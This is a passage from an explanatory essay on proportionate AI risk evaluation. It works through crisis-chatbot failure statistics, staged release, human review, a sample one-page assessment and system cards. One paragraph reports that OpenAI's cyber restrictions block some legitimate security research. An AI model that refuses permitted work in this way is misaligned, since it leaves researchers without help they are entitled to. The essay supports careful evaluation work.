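The benefit of a good conversation is hard to measure, and a developer has an incentive to overestimate it. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for a better alternative, such as handing over to a trained counsellor, before deciding that exceeding a ceiling doesn't matter.

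### How much testing is proportionate?

Testing every setting takes money and experts' time. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) observes that evaluations are much easier to design around a few especially important groups, because each group needs enough data. Regulators face the same problem when they decide which tests to require.

The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on the question, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out the results. Under EU law, a public measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Applied to a test of an AI model:

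- A suitable test provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as interference with the company's business.
- A balanced test is worth its burden, given how dangerous the model seems and how large the company is.

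Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is the risk that criminals will use a model to find unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so a regulator might stop there. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

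They do not offer a way to calculate the right amount of testing. They say that researchers still lack good methods for comparing how informative two tests are, and that the final choice involves a value judgement.

In the crisis setting, easy tests should be interpreted the opposite way. The danger there comes from a lack of skill, so failing an easy test is evidence of danger, but passing one is little evidence of safety. A chatbot that misses a plain statement of suicidal intent will probably miss a veiled one too, but recognising the plain statement doesn't show that it would recognise a veiled one.

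A small test can still save effort. If a chatbot failed four or more of 100 realistic crisis tests, its evaluator could reject it under the 1% ceiling, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would fail that many only about 2% of the time. This test has a 74% chance of rejecting the old model and a 93% chance of rejecting the new one. Showing that a chatbot meets the ceiling takes at least 300 tests without a failure, so the evaluator can keep the larger test for models that the small one doesn't reject.

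### Choices between release and refusal

A developer whose model fails in one setting can restrict its use there and release it for everything else. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it tightened the default limits on riskier hacking requests because its tests had shown that the models could find and exploit software flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits block some legitimate security research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted work. Anthropic varies the restriction by user. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

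After restricting a setting, the developer has to measure how many dangerous conversations still get through and how many harmless ones are blocked. Suppose the new chatbot would have failed in 700 of 10,000 crisis conversations. It now hands 9,000 of the 10,000 to a counsellor, including only half of the 700. It will fail in 350 of the 1,000 conversations it keeps, which is 35% of those conversations but 3.5% of all crisis conversations. Only the second rate, compared with the original 7%, shows whether the restriction has helped.

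The handover could also change which model is better. If it prevented the same share of crisis failures in both models, that share would have to exceed about 97.5% for the new model to do less harm.

Human review lets the system keep working while people check some of its answers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an AI agent and its reviewers together. Their method searches for the rule that requires the least human review, then tests that rule on new cases. They tried it on 16 AI systems with 750 questions about patients' medical records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Raising accuracy to 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

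The average therefore hid a large difference in how much work was left for people. But the target of 76% is low for medicine, and the questions were about past cases rather than patients waiting for treatment. To bring the crisis failure rate down to 1%, reviewers would have to prevent 80% of the old chatbot's failures and about 86% of the new one's. The developer would then need to check whether reviewers achieved this, including in conversations nobody had flagged, and whether they became less careful as their workload grew.

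In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group of users first. If 1% of the invented chatbot's million conversations went to the new model, about 100 would involve people in crisis. The developer would expect seven failures instead of the old model's five, a difference too small to detect. At 10%, the developer would expect 70 failures instead of 50. That difference would probably be enough to raise concern, but about 20 more people in crisis would have received a failed response by then. A staged release is better at revealing large, unexpected problems than at measuring small changes. It can do either only if somebody grades the conversations.

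### A one-page assessment

An assessment of the new chatbot could fit on one page. The test results below, shown with 95% confidence intervals, are invented to match the failure rates in the running example.

| Item | Assessment of the new model |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The new model with the instructions and filters it will have in the developer's own app |
| Settings tested | Ordinary use, about 99% of conversations; people in crisis, about 1% |
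| Settings untested | Temporary chats; products that other companies build on the model; crisis conversations of more than 50 messages |
| Ordinary use | New model: 5 failures in 10,000 tests, or 0.05% (0.02% to 0.12%). Old model: 10 in 10,000, or 0.1% (0.05% to 0.18%). Ceiling of 0.2%: both pass |
| People in crisis | New model: 210 failures in 3,000 tests, or 7% (6.1% to 7.9%). Old model: 150 in 3,000, or 5% (4.2% to 5.8%). Ceiling of 1%: both fail |
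| Grading | Automated; clinicians read every crisis reply that the grader flagged and 300 that it passed |
| Spillover | Conversations are separate, but training on them could carry failures into the next model |
| Severity | The old model does less harm if a crisis failure is more than about 2.5 times as bad as an ordinary one |
| Decision | Do not release the new model. Keep the old one, but hand crisis conversations to counsellors, using a separate detector |
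| Check afterwards | Have clinicians read a random sample of conversations that the detector passed, and count missed crises |
| Reopen the assessment if | The model, its instructions or the detector changes; the chatbot gets a new tool; crisis conversations exceed 2% of use; a user comes to serious harm after a conversation |

The new model's advantage in ordinary use may be due to chance, because the intervals overlap considerably, but its disadvantage in the crisis setting is fairly certain. The old model also exceeds the limit on crisis failures. The developer keeps it only because people already rely on it, and the handover has to prevent at least 80% of its crisis failures to meet that limit.

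Published system cards contain parts of this form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on users under 18, agents, health and mental health, the last of which uses simulated users. It also covers internal deployment, a forecast of misbehaviour in employees' coding sessions, and tests by outside evaluators. This is far more detailed than one average score, but the card's first nine chapters have no heading on the share of use in each setting, the severity of failures there or the settings that OpenAI did not test. A reader would need that information to calculate expected harm or apply the worst-setting rule.

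The card does have something like the last row of the form. OpenAI (2026) records in its change log that it corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had configured the original tests wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model but put it in a new setting.

Cards also need to state which version of a system each result describes. Anthropic has run its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives Claude in its app, to get a clearer view of the model itself. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the app's instructions than without them. Updates to those instructions also dealt with most of the problems Anthropic had found in Fable 5's replies about suicide and self-harm. A charity that built a crisis line on the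 same model would not automatically get that protection, so it would need to run tests with its own instructions.
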